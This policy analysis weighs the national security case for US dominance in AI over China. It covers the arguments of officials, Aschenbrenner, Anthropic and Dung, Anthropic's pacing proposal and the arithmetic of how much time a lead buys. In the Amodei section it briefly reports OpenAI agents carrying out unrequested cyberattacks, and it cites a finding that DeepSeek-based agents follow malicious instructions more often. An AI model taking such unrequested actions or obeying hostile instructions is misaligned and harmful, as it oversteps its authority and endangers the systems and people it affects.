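# Chinese Communist Party Control of AI and the National Security Case for US Dominance

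## The question and its background

Almost all of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are based in the United States and China, and both governments treat the technology as a source of national power. Many American officials, executives and analysts argue that AI controlled by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which governs China, would endanger the United States and other democracies. They conclude that the United States must stay ahead. President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

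The national security case for US dominance in AI makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that advanced AI led or controlled by the Chinese Communist Party would threaten other countries, and the second is that US dominance is the right response.

### The threat claim and the response claim

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) is a typical statement of the threat claim. Anthropic is an American company that makes the Claude models and competes with Chinese developers. It argues that authoritarian rulers have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove that limit. It also argues that frontier AI will shape the military balance and speed up research in other strategic technologies.

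Arthur Herman goes further in an essay for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. He writes that Beijing wants to replace societies founded on liberal principles with a "totalitarian template" of its own. Most of his evidence concerns surveillance inside China, especially of the Uighur minority in Xinjiang, and the Chinese military's plans for drones and data analysis. He offers much less evidence that Beijing wants to remake other societies, mainly China's efforts to shape facial-recognition standards at a United Nations agency.

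The threat claim can hold even if China is not first in AI, so a US lead would leave part of the danger in place. The cameras and checkpoints in Xinjiang run on technology much less advanced than today's best models. In the worse of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese developers are competitive near the frontier, and the company warns that faster adoption and cheap exports could make up for somewhat weaker models.

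The claim that the US should respond by seeking dominance appears most plainly in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). In its opening statement, Trump calls it a national security imperative to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Dominance here means an advantage large enough to set terms for others, which is more than having the best model in a given month. According to the plan's introduction, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and collect the economic and military benefits.

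The threat from CCP control of AI justifies seeking US dominance only if several further premises hold. The United States must be able to achieve dominance and keep it. That dominance must prevent the harms that people fear from the CCP. Pursuing it must not create equally large dangers, and there must be no easier remedy that works as well. Someone can reject any of these premises and still accept the whole threat claim.

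Dung (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argues roughly this way. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Dung accepts that an adversary might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all rivals, and he considers limiting that risk the most significant supposed benefit of racing. He then argues that this benefit is an equally good reason for international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, and that racing adds catastrophic risks of its own. He writes about adversaries in general, but the reasoning applies unchanged to the CCP. A critic who thinks he is naive about cooperation disagrees with his remedy but may share his fear of an adversary gaining such an advantage.

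A person who thought Chinese AI harmless could also want US dominance just for the benefits the White House expects from AI leadership, which include new medicines, new materials and well-paid construction jobs. Proof that Chinese police use AI to repress people supports the threat claim, but Washington would still have to decide what to do about it. Proof that US chip restrictions leak weakens one version of the response without showing whether the threat is real.

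### The party-state

China is a party-state in which the CCP directs the government, the courts and the armed forces. Xi Jinping leads both the Party and the state. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the Party's army, and its members swear their oath to the Party. American writers often say "the CCP" where they would say "the government" for another country, because no separate institution has the standing to refuse the Party's orders.

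China's leaders direct AI development partly through national plans and public money. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to a US House committee that Beijing has made "embodied AI" (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) a priority of its latest Five-Year Plan and a target for a $138 billion national venture fund. He also said that local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators record training data for robots.

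The companies include the start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and Alibaba, a large internet firm. Their aims do not always match the state's. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI, although DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying. A claim about what "China wants" may therefore be true of the leadership but false of a laboratory, or the reverse. Herman writes that under Chinese law anything private companies develop in AI automatically belongs to the PLA, but he cites no law for this. The Party's actual powers over these firms are a separate question.

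### Frontier models and the inputs behind them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and computer code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The group of frontier models changes quickly. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, The Korea Times reported. By September, newer models from four American companies had helped push it down to ninth. Because the frontier changes so quickly, analysts usually measure a lead by how many months a Chinese model takes to match an earlier American one.

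Building a frontier model takes compute, talent, data and energy.

Compute is processing power, chiefly from advanced chips. Developers need it to train models and to run them whenever customers use them. Anthropic attributes most past gains in AI capability to using more compute. Compute is also expensive. Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, according to Chan, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

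China is strong in talent. Chan told the committee that researchers from China made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Anthropic concedes that Chinese laboratories also have plenty of data.

US officials sound more worried about energy than about any other part of their own position. Some American data centres now each draw about a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. On its web page for *America's AI Action Plan*, the administration concedes that US energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid.

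Of the four inputs, compute is the easiest for Washington to withhold. Researchers can move, data can be copied, and China generates its own electricity. But the best chips are physical goods, and making them depends on a handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The White House plan states that the United States and its allies hold near-monopolies in many steps of chipmaking, and that denying compute to adversaries is a matter of both competition and security.

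Three more terms recur in the dispute:

- Export controls are US rules that require a licence to supply listed goods, here advanced chips and chipmaking tools, to listed countries or firms. The stated purpose of the October 2022 controls was to hold back China's military modernisation, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* records.
- Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that it takes on some of the other's abilities. It is a standard technique across the industry. US agencies accuse Chinese developers of doing it to American models through unauthorised access, and Beijing rejects the accusation.
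- An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, while most of the top American ones are available only as a paid service.

### What "Super Intelligence" means in official US usage

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The change can mislead readers, because the order gives the new term exactly the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law (the full text is printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, so it would include software that suggests films.

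Researchers and companies instead use "superintelligence", normally one word, to mean a still hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that even the government mixes its terms, using both "Super Intelligence" and "AI" on the same State Department page.

Some sources use "super intelligence", or "SI", to mean AI in general, which can mislead readers who know only the researchers' use of the term for superhuman machines. After Trump and Xi met in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", in the version printed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He was talking about military AI of any kind. Similarly, the "US Super Intelligence semiconductors"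 in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) are ordinary AI chips.

The White House also announced in September that Xi had agreed to the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua still used "AI" in its account of the November meeting.

The official meaning may still change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, but Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that only Congress can put one into statute.

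### Timeline

Washington has tightened its technology rules during a year of frequent meetings between Presidents Trump and Xi. They are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | China's central government issues its New Generation AI Development Plan, which sets the goal of making China the world centre of AI innovation by 2030. | Hudson Institute |
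| 7 October 2022 | The US Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. | Mondaq |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases its R1 model. | The Korea Times |
| July 2025 | The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan. | White House |
| 2025 | China launches the AI Plus programme to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, research and public services. | Chan |
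| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing. | The Straits Times |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, ranks third in the world shortly after its release. | The Korea Times |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington and agree to set up a channel for AI incidents. | CBS News |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump signs the order on the term "Super Intelligence". | Hindustan Times |
| 16 November 2026 | The US Commerce Department releases a rule on remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, due to take effect on 19 November. | National Law Review |
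| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen. | The Straits Times |

### Four positions and where they part

The White House and Herman want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. They believe the threat from China justifies US dominance, and that the United States should achieve it by building faster, removing regulation and spreading American technology abroad.

Anthropic also hopes to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, partly for safety reasons. The company argues that when rivals are closely matched, developers feel pressure to release models without prudent testing and governments hesitate to regulate.

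Dung rejects racing altogether. Chan holds that China is running a different race, or several, in which cheap and efficient models, wide adoption and robots matter more than reaching AGI first. He still supports export controls and wants American models to keep their advantage, so he disagrees with the White House mainly about what the competition consists of.

People disagree partly about how far the Chinese Communist Party controls China's AI companies, and about what it already does with their products at home and in the People's Liberation Army. If the Party's control turned out to be loose, a strong Chinese model would look more like a competitor's product and less like a tool of the state.

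The size of the US lead is also disputed. Chan's estimate in April was close to the "at least several months" that Anthropic gave in May, while Trump said in September that the lead was a year or more. It is also unclear what advantage a lead of any size would bring. Dung doubts that the winner of a race would gain decisive superiority, and Anthropic itself warns that the word "race" suggests a finish line that does not exist.

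People who agree that a US lead in AI is worth having disagree about how to keep it. Anthropic believes export controls have held Chinese laboratories back and wants the controls tightened. Chan agrees that they have slowed China in the near term, but he thinks they may speed up the development of its chip industry in the long run.

Dung's alternative to racing depends heavily on what Washington and Beijing can agree on. Anthropic expects talks on safety to go best when the United States is far ahead. When Trump was asked in September about working with China on AI, he replied that a country in the lead does not "open it up".

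## The case for outrunning China

Trump's refusal in September to open up American AI to China drew on an argument that American officials, investors and analysts had been making since at least 2023. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI will decide which countries hold economic and military power.
2. The Chinese Communist Party can direct what Chinese companies build.
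3. The Party would use an advantage in AI to coerce other states and entrench its own rule.
4. The United States can hold a lead over China.
5. Slowing down would forfeit that lead.

If all five are true, the United States has good reason to develop AI as fast as it can and to deny China the means to keep up.

### Premise 1: advanced AI will decide economic and military power

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI when the AI Action Plan came out, said the United States "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). At a Breitbart News event in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He seemed to be answering Americans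 who object to data centres near their homes, according to the newspaper. In these remarks, neither official explained how AI would matter more than an army.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for outrunning China in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*. He expects the owners of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, to run billions of copies as scientists and engineers, which would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He argues that a country one to three years ahead in AI would then have weapons decades ahead of its rivals'.

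Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead of decades is worth. He estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq. The coalition barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery, but it won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He thinks a similar lead could defeat even nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch.

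The Gulf War supports only the last step of this reasoning, that a gap of decades can win a war, and even there the two armies differed in training as well as equipment. The earlier step, in which AI turns a lead of a year or two into a gap of decades, has no precedent. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical friction would slow progress.

### Premise 2: the Party can direct what Chinese companies build

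Without this premise, a Chinese lead would be mainly a commercial problem. The people who rely on it tend to assert it rather than argue for it. Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, simply writes in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the Communist Party is developing AI. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, claims that the Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector", in a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2026). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, or FDD (2025), told the US Commerce Department that the Party had built national champions across the whole Chinese AI industry.

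Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study what trade with China means for national security. In its *2024 Report to Congress*, the Commission found that state-owned enterprises' share of the market value of China's 100 largest listed firms had grown to 54 percent by June 2024. It also judged that Xi had gathered so much personal authority that probably nobody could talk him out of a decision that risked war.

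Those figures cover the whole economy, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are private start-ups, so a growing state sector is weak evidence about them. Chan testified that some Chinese companies talk about pursuing AGI while policymakers do not, which also suggests that the Party directs them fairly loosely. But the premise requires only that the Party could give orders when it mattered, and companies with their own aims could still have to obey.

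### Premise 3: the Party would coerce other states and entrench its rule

Andreessen writes that China's leaders see AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control, full stop". He expects them to spread that model abroad through 5G networks, development loans and consumer apps such as TikTok. He is wrong that control is their only aim, since Beijing's AI Plus programme also covers factories, hospitals and research. But this doesn't refute his premise that they want AI for control, because a government can want both productivity and control.

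Aschenbrenner's better argument is that AI might make a dictatorship permanent for the first time. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse orders or stage a coup. A leader with perfectly obedient robots would face neither danger, and could use AI to screen every citizen for disloyalty. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what the Party intends. He argues from its record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and the threats against Taiwan, that nobody should count on its restraint.

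As evidence of coercion abroad, the Commission cites violence against Philippine vessels at a disputed shoal in the South China Sea and a declaration by 53 African governments supporting "all efforts" by China to "reunify" with Taiwan. At least 49 of the 53 had received loan commitments from China or Chinese lenders. The declaration is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost every African state signed it and almost every signatory had borrowed, so there are hardly any non-borrowers to compare them with.

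J. Michael Waller, who wrote the 2025 report *Code and Country*, makes the strongest claim. He is a former CIA operative now at the Center for Security Policy, a conservative think tank in Washington. In a news release quoted by The Center Square, he said that by the Party's own doctrine, "peaceful coexistence is not an option".

Victor Gao, vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, describes China's aims as defensive. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". He added that China's grip on rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need, would keep the United States from using AI for evil. Threatening to withhold raw materials is the sort of pressure we would expect if this premise is true, although Washington applies similar pressure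 with chips.

### Premise 4: the United States can hold a lead

Trump said in September that the United States was ahead "by a lot" and would keep it that way (CBS News). Other supporters of the case sound much less confident, and at times so does the administration. In May, Bessent described China as "trailing substantially" (IANS, *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*), but a month later he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks worried that same month about China eroding the US lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*). Waller's report puts China on the "cusp" of world leadership (Fox News, *Former CIA operative says US will 'lose everything'*).

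These statements are consistent only if the lead is large but fragile, and Aschenbrenner explains how it could be both. In 2024 he expected that within a few years American algorithms might be worth as much as 10 or even 100 times more computing power. He also thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal those algorithms, or the finished models. China could also outbuild the United States, having added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the whole US has. "The US has a lead. We just have to keep it," he wrote, but he thought the country was failing to do so.

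He warned that China could compete, but he rated its models as level with those of second-tier American laboratories at best. The warning has held up better than the rating, which became outdated when Kimi K3 briefly held third place in July 2026.

The White House also expected China to follow closely. Its AI Action Plan describes the dangers of American frontier models as "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". On that view, the United States can keep its lead only by developing better models before China catches up.

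### Premise 5: slowing down forfeits the lead

"We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Bessent said, according to NDTV Profit. Trump told reporters after his September summit with Xi that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". Aschenbrenner has the most careful response to the obvious objection that the two countries could agree to slow down together.

He contrasts AI with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s. Washington and Moscow could cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads. A side that secretly built more would still have faced destruction, so it had little to gain by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI would bring decisive superiority, cheating would gain a great deal. Each government would fear that the other had a secret crash programme, and both would be tempted to start one. He calls it "fanciful" to hope for a safety treaty while the race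 is close.

This argument has the same weakness as premise 1. If a lead of a few months is worth much less than Aschenbrenner thinks, cheating is less tempting and an agreement is easier to keep.

He would also have American developers delay by perhaps six months at a critical point, because he expects serious dangers from AI systems that people cannot reliably control. He wants a lead of about two years to make that delay possible. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on the spread of dangerous AI. Anthropic has since made a similar case for a lead that allows time for safety.

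Andreessen thinks pausing AI to gain time would do harm and bring no benefit. He calls the idea that AI might decide to kill people "a profound category error", arguing that AI is code that people own and control.

Premises 4 and 5 are also in tension, because the larger the US lead, the less a short pause endangers it. Trump put the lead at a year or more. If the United States stopped for six months while China kept its present pace, a 12-month lead would shrink to six months. A supporter can answer that six months could be decisive once AI is speeding up its own development, but that again relies on Aschenbrenner's forecast and does not follow from the lead Trump described.

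The administration's position is less absolute than its slogans. In May, Bessent said officials were working on "the exact calculus between innovation and safety", IANS reported. Under the AI Action Plan, the Commerce Department is to test frontier models for national security risks, and intelligence agencies are to watch foreign frontier projects.

### Superintelligence or lost markets

Supporters of outrunning China fear different things. Aschenbrenner fears that China will reach superintelligence first. The Commission's top recommendation concerns AGI, which it defines as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

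Waller mostly fears a loss that could come sooner, in which China dominates the world market and sets the standards. In that case, "we end up working for the Chinese Communist Party", he told Fox News Digital in an interview that WCCS Radio reposted. His report also lists surveillance, propaganda, military expansion and control over raw materials. The White House plan warns that allies will come to depend on Chinese technology if the United States doesn't supply them. Andreessen belongs mainly in this group too, because he expects harm from the Party's use of AI but none from AI acting by itself.

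These writers have good reasons to rest their case on near-term AI. Their argument then does not depend on a forecast about superintelligence. Customers and standards bodies are choosing technology now, and those choices are hard to reverse, so a country that waited for proof of superintelligence might by then have lost those decisions. Much of the evidence for their argument also exists already. The think tank CNAS (2026) found that Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. It also cited a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

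CNAS concludes that Washington should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, not only by how far they trail American ones. That makes the threat easier to prove, but it also makes the threat a weaker argument for racing, because a more advanced American model doesn't make a Chinese one less useful to a hacker. CNAS's recommendations are largely defensive. For example, it wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release.

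### The policies that follow

The White House plan turns the case into policy in four main ways:

- **Faster building.** Agencies would speed up permits for data centres, chip factories and power supply, under the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!"
- **Lighter regulation.** Trump had already revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. The plan tells agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when they hand out AI-related money.
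- **Exports of American AI.** The Commerce Department would collect proposals from industry for packages of chips, models, software and standards, to sell to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance".
- **Denial of chips.** Officials would explore ways to verify where advanced chips are, step up checks in countries where smuggling is likely and extend controls to the components of chipmaking machines. Allies that sold China what the United States withheld could face tariffs.

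Building and deregulation follow mainly from premise 5. Denial follows from premises 1 and 4, and exports address the more immediate fear of losing markets. The policies conflict in places. Any chip exported to a third country could be smuggled into China. The plan also encourages American open-weight models in the hope that they become global standards, but Chinese companies can download them too.

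The Commission had proposed a larger role for government in 2024, when its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bomb during the Second World War. Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies the top US priority rating, "DX", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

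Michael Kuiken defended the idea in an interview with Axios (2025), saying that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". That fairly described American laboratories but, according to Chan's testimony, not China's policymakers. The White House plan instead relies on "private-sector-led innovation".

Andreessen wanted even less government direction. He would let companies build "as fast and aggressively as they can", with no subsidies for start-ups and no barriers to open-source AI. He also wanted American AI to dominate "ultimately inside China itself", which is hard to reconcile with refusing to sell China the technology.

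### Facts, predictions and value judgements

| Premise | Kind of claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI will decide economic and military power | Prediction | AI's effect on growth, research and weapons as it improves |
| 2. The Party can direct companies | Factual | Chinese law and the Party's past treatment of companies |
| 3. The Party would coerce and entrench | Prediction from a factual record | Its conduct so far, at home and abroad |
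| 4. The US can hold a lead | Factual about today, prediction about later | Model tests now, then chip supply, theft and energy |
| 5. Slowing down forfeits the lead | Prediction | How fast China catches up, and whether it would also slow down |

The conclusion also depends on two value judgements, neither of which is among the five premises. One is that American leadership in AI would be better for the world than Chinese leadership. Waller treats this as obvious in *AI is America’s strategic asset China plans to dominate*, writing that "America must always dominate in AI". Aschenbrenner gives a reason that people outside the United States could share. He says he does not know which values are right, and so prefers political systems that allow competition and can correct their mistakes.

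The other value judgement is that losing to China would be worse than the accidents and misuse that rushing might cause. Andreessen avoids much of this comparison by denying that AI could turn on people, but Aschenbrenner has to make it. Two people who accept all his forecasts could still weigh the two dangers differently.

### Who gains from the argument

Critics object that the case for outrunning China is profitable for the people who make it. Andreessen himself said that once China comes up in Washington, officials suddenly conclude that "we need American technology companies to succeed", according to Fortune (2023). The essayist Alan Jacobs, in margin notes on Andreessen's essay, asks why the United States could not thwart China's plans without enriching Andreessen. Aschenbrenner later founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to a course page from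 Aalborg University. Axios (2025) described the AI Action Plan as a green light for industry to move as fast as it wants in the name of global competition. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) advertised business support for the plan and quotes the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for large companies.

But an interested party can be right, so Andreessen's arguments should be judged on their merits. In the same essay, after accusing some supporters of AI regulation of seeking protection from competitors, he writes that it is not enough to "impugn their motives" and that readers should judge their arguments on the merits too.

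Parts of the case also run against commercial interests, since chip controls reduce American chipmakers' sales. The objection matters most for premise 5, the claim that regulation would lose the race, because avoiding regulation saves AI companies money. The companies know better than outsiders how much a safety rule would slow them down, and they have a reason to exaggerate. Anyone can check the Party's record in Xinjiang and Hong Kong, so an investor's stake in AI is no reason to doubt it.

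## The case for a lead that buys time for safety

Some people want the United States to lead China in AI so that it can slow down without falling behind. They accept most of the case for outrunning China but doubt that developers working at full speed can keep very capable AI under control. They argue that a country with a close rival has to release whatever it has built, while a country that is well ahead can use some of its lead for testing and research. Aschenbrenner's proposed six-month delay was an early version of the idea. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have since done the most to develop it, although they also sell the technology they want to slow.

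### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic divides the competition with China into four fronts. The first is intelligence, or who develops the most capable models. The second is how well each country uses AI at home, and the third is whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on. The fourth is resilience, or staying politically stable while AI disrupts the economy, which Anthropic mentions but does not discuss in detail. The company ranks intelligence first because it expects capable models to change the military balance most and to attract customers.

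Both scenarios start in 2026, when American models are some months ahead. Chinese laboratories are short of chips, but they stay close by smuggling restricted American chips, renting them in data centres abroad, and distilling American models.

In the first scenario, Washington closes off both routes. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, so China does not match that year's best American models until 2029 or 2030. Other countries buy American AI and join a coalition of democracies that sets the rules. The coalition becomes more attractive as it grows, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance.

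In the second scenario, Washington leaves the routes open or loosens its controls, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Beijing adopts AI in its economy and army faster than the United States does. Chinese military hackers get into more foreign infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, slightly weaker AI to much of the developing world.

The two scenarios differ in adoption, exports and cyber defence as well as in the size of the lead, so comparing them doesn't show how much the lead alone helps. China might, for example, trail by 18 months and still adopt AI faster, which happens in neither scenario.

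Anthropic's best example of using a lead is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities without human help. The company released it only to selected partners in April 2026. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure. A lead of a few months did help defenders in this case, but nobody had to slow AI development to get that benefit.

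The argument for slowing down depends more on Anthropic's claim that a close race discourages caution. The claim is plausible, but a government with a comfortable lead won't necessarily be cautious. Trump refused to slow down even though he put the lead at a year or more.

### From regulation to pacing

The May paper doesn't call for American companies to slow down. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on that essay, faults him for offering at most "a slight moderation".

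In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Amodei wanted democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. He also wanted outside experts to test every frontier model and governments to have the power to block dangerous ones, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He thought stricter measures might become necessary later.

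By September, Amodei (2026) had concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

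Amodei argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn much more from today's models. He thinks "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

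He calls this pacing. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators working at each company would check that they did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to get authoritarian states to join.

The lead over China limits how much democracies can slow AI development. If they slow down by more than that lead, Amodei writes, projects associated with the CCP "will pull ahead". Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies Chinese AI, quotes this passage and Amodei's conclusion that the lead should be "as large as possible". To protect the lead, Amodei supports limits on chip sales, better security against theft and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

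Amodei published a second part on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. It had also begun waiting 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on its successors, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The company says it has moved more than 100 employees from developing capabilities to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. But Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

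Anthropic would profit from much of this programme. Chip controls and curbs on distillation hold back cheaper Chinese competitors, and promoting American AI abroad brings in customers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, telling investors about a $30 trillion market and already winning the race it proposed to slow. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objects that safety rules written for companies with large legal teams would shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker. Others doubt the acceleration itself. Scientific American quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who says the big AI companies have joined a "hype train" about self-improving AI.

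The six-week delay suggests the opposite, because Anthropic loses time while its competitors keep working. Karpf concludes that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. Amodei partly agrees, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### How much time a lead buys

A simple calculation can illustrate, though not forecast, how long a leader can slow down before the follower catches up. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction r of its former pace, while the follower continues at full pace. Each month the follower makes one month of progress and the leader makes r months, so the gap shrinks by 1 − r months. The follower catches up after L/(1 − r) months.

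| Lead (L) | Leader's pace (r) | Months until the follower draws level | Extra time the leader gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.5 | 14 | 7 months |
| 7 months | 0.75 | 28 | 7 months |
| 18 months | 0.5 | 36 | 18 months |
| 18 months | 0.75 | 72 | 18 months |

The most a leader can delay without losing first place is the length of its lead. A leader with a 7-month lead could work at half pace and take 14 months to do 7 months of work, or work at three-quarters pace and take 28 months to do 21 months of work. It gains 7 extra months either way.

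Amodei hopes for an extra year or two for safety work, but he also writes that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A lead of that size could provide one extra year at best, and taking it would use up the whole lead. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants by 2028 would be just enough for the year or two Amodei hopes for.

If Chinese laboratories could advance only by copying American ones, they would slow down whenever the Americans did and never catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes them as only partly dependent on American work and compares them to cyclists riding in a leader's slipstream. They distil American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and buy training data cheaply a few months after American companies paid full price.

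ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States in this way. The estimate builds on work by IFP, a think tank, which calculated that the American compute advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimated that distillation closes about half of that lead, though the evidence is scarce.

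If copying can bring a laboratory close to the frontier but never past it, Chinese developers would have to close the larger gap of 13.5 months on their own to overtake the United States. At half pace, that gap would last 27 months, compared with 14 months for a 7-month gap, so the United States would gain 13 months. Chinese models would still get closer in the meantime.

American companies could also finish their models on schedule but release them later, which would give them longer to test each one. Chinese laboratories would then have fewer new models to learn from, and according to ChinaTalk, the true gap between American and Chinese capabilities might hold steady or even widen. But delaying releases isn't pacing, because capabilities inside the companies would grow as fast as before.

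### When a leader would choose caution

The arithmetic takes it for granted that the leader is willing to slow down. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out when a leader would choose caution in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which uses game theory to model a race to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has these variables:

- There are n teams, and only the first to succeed matters.
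- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

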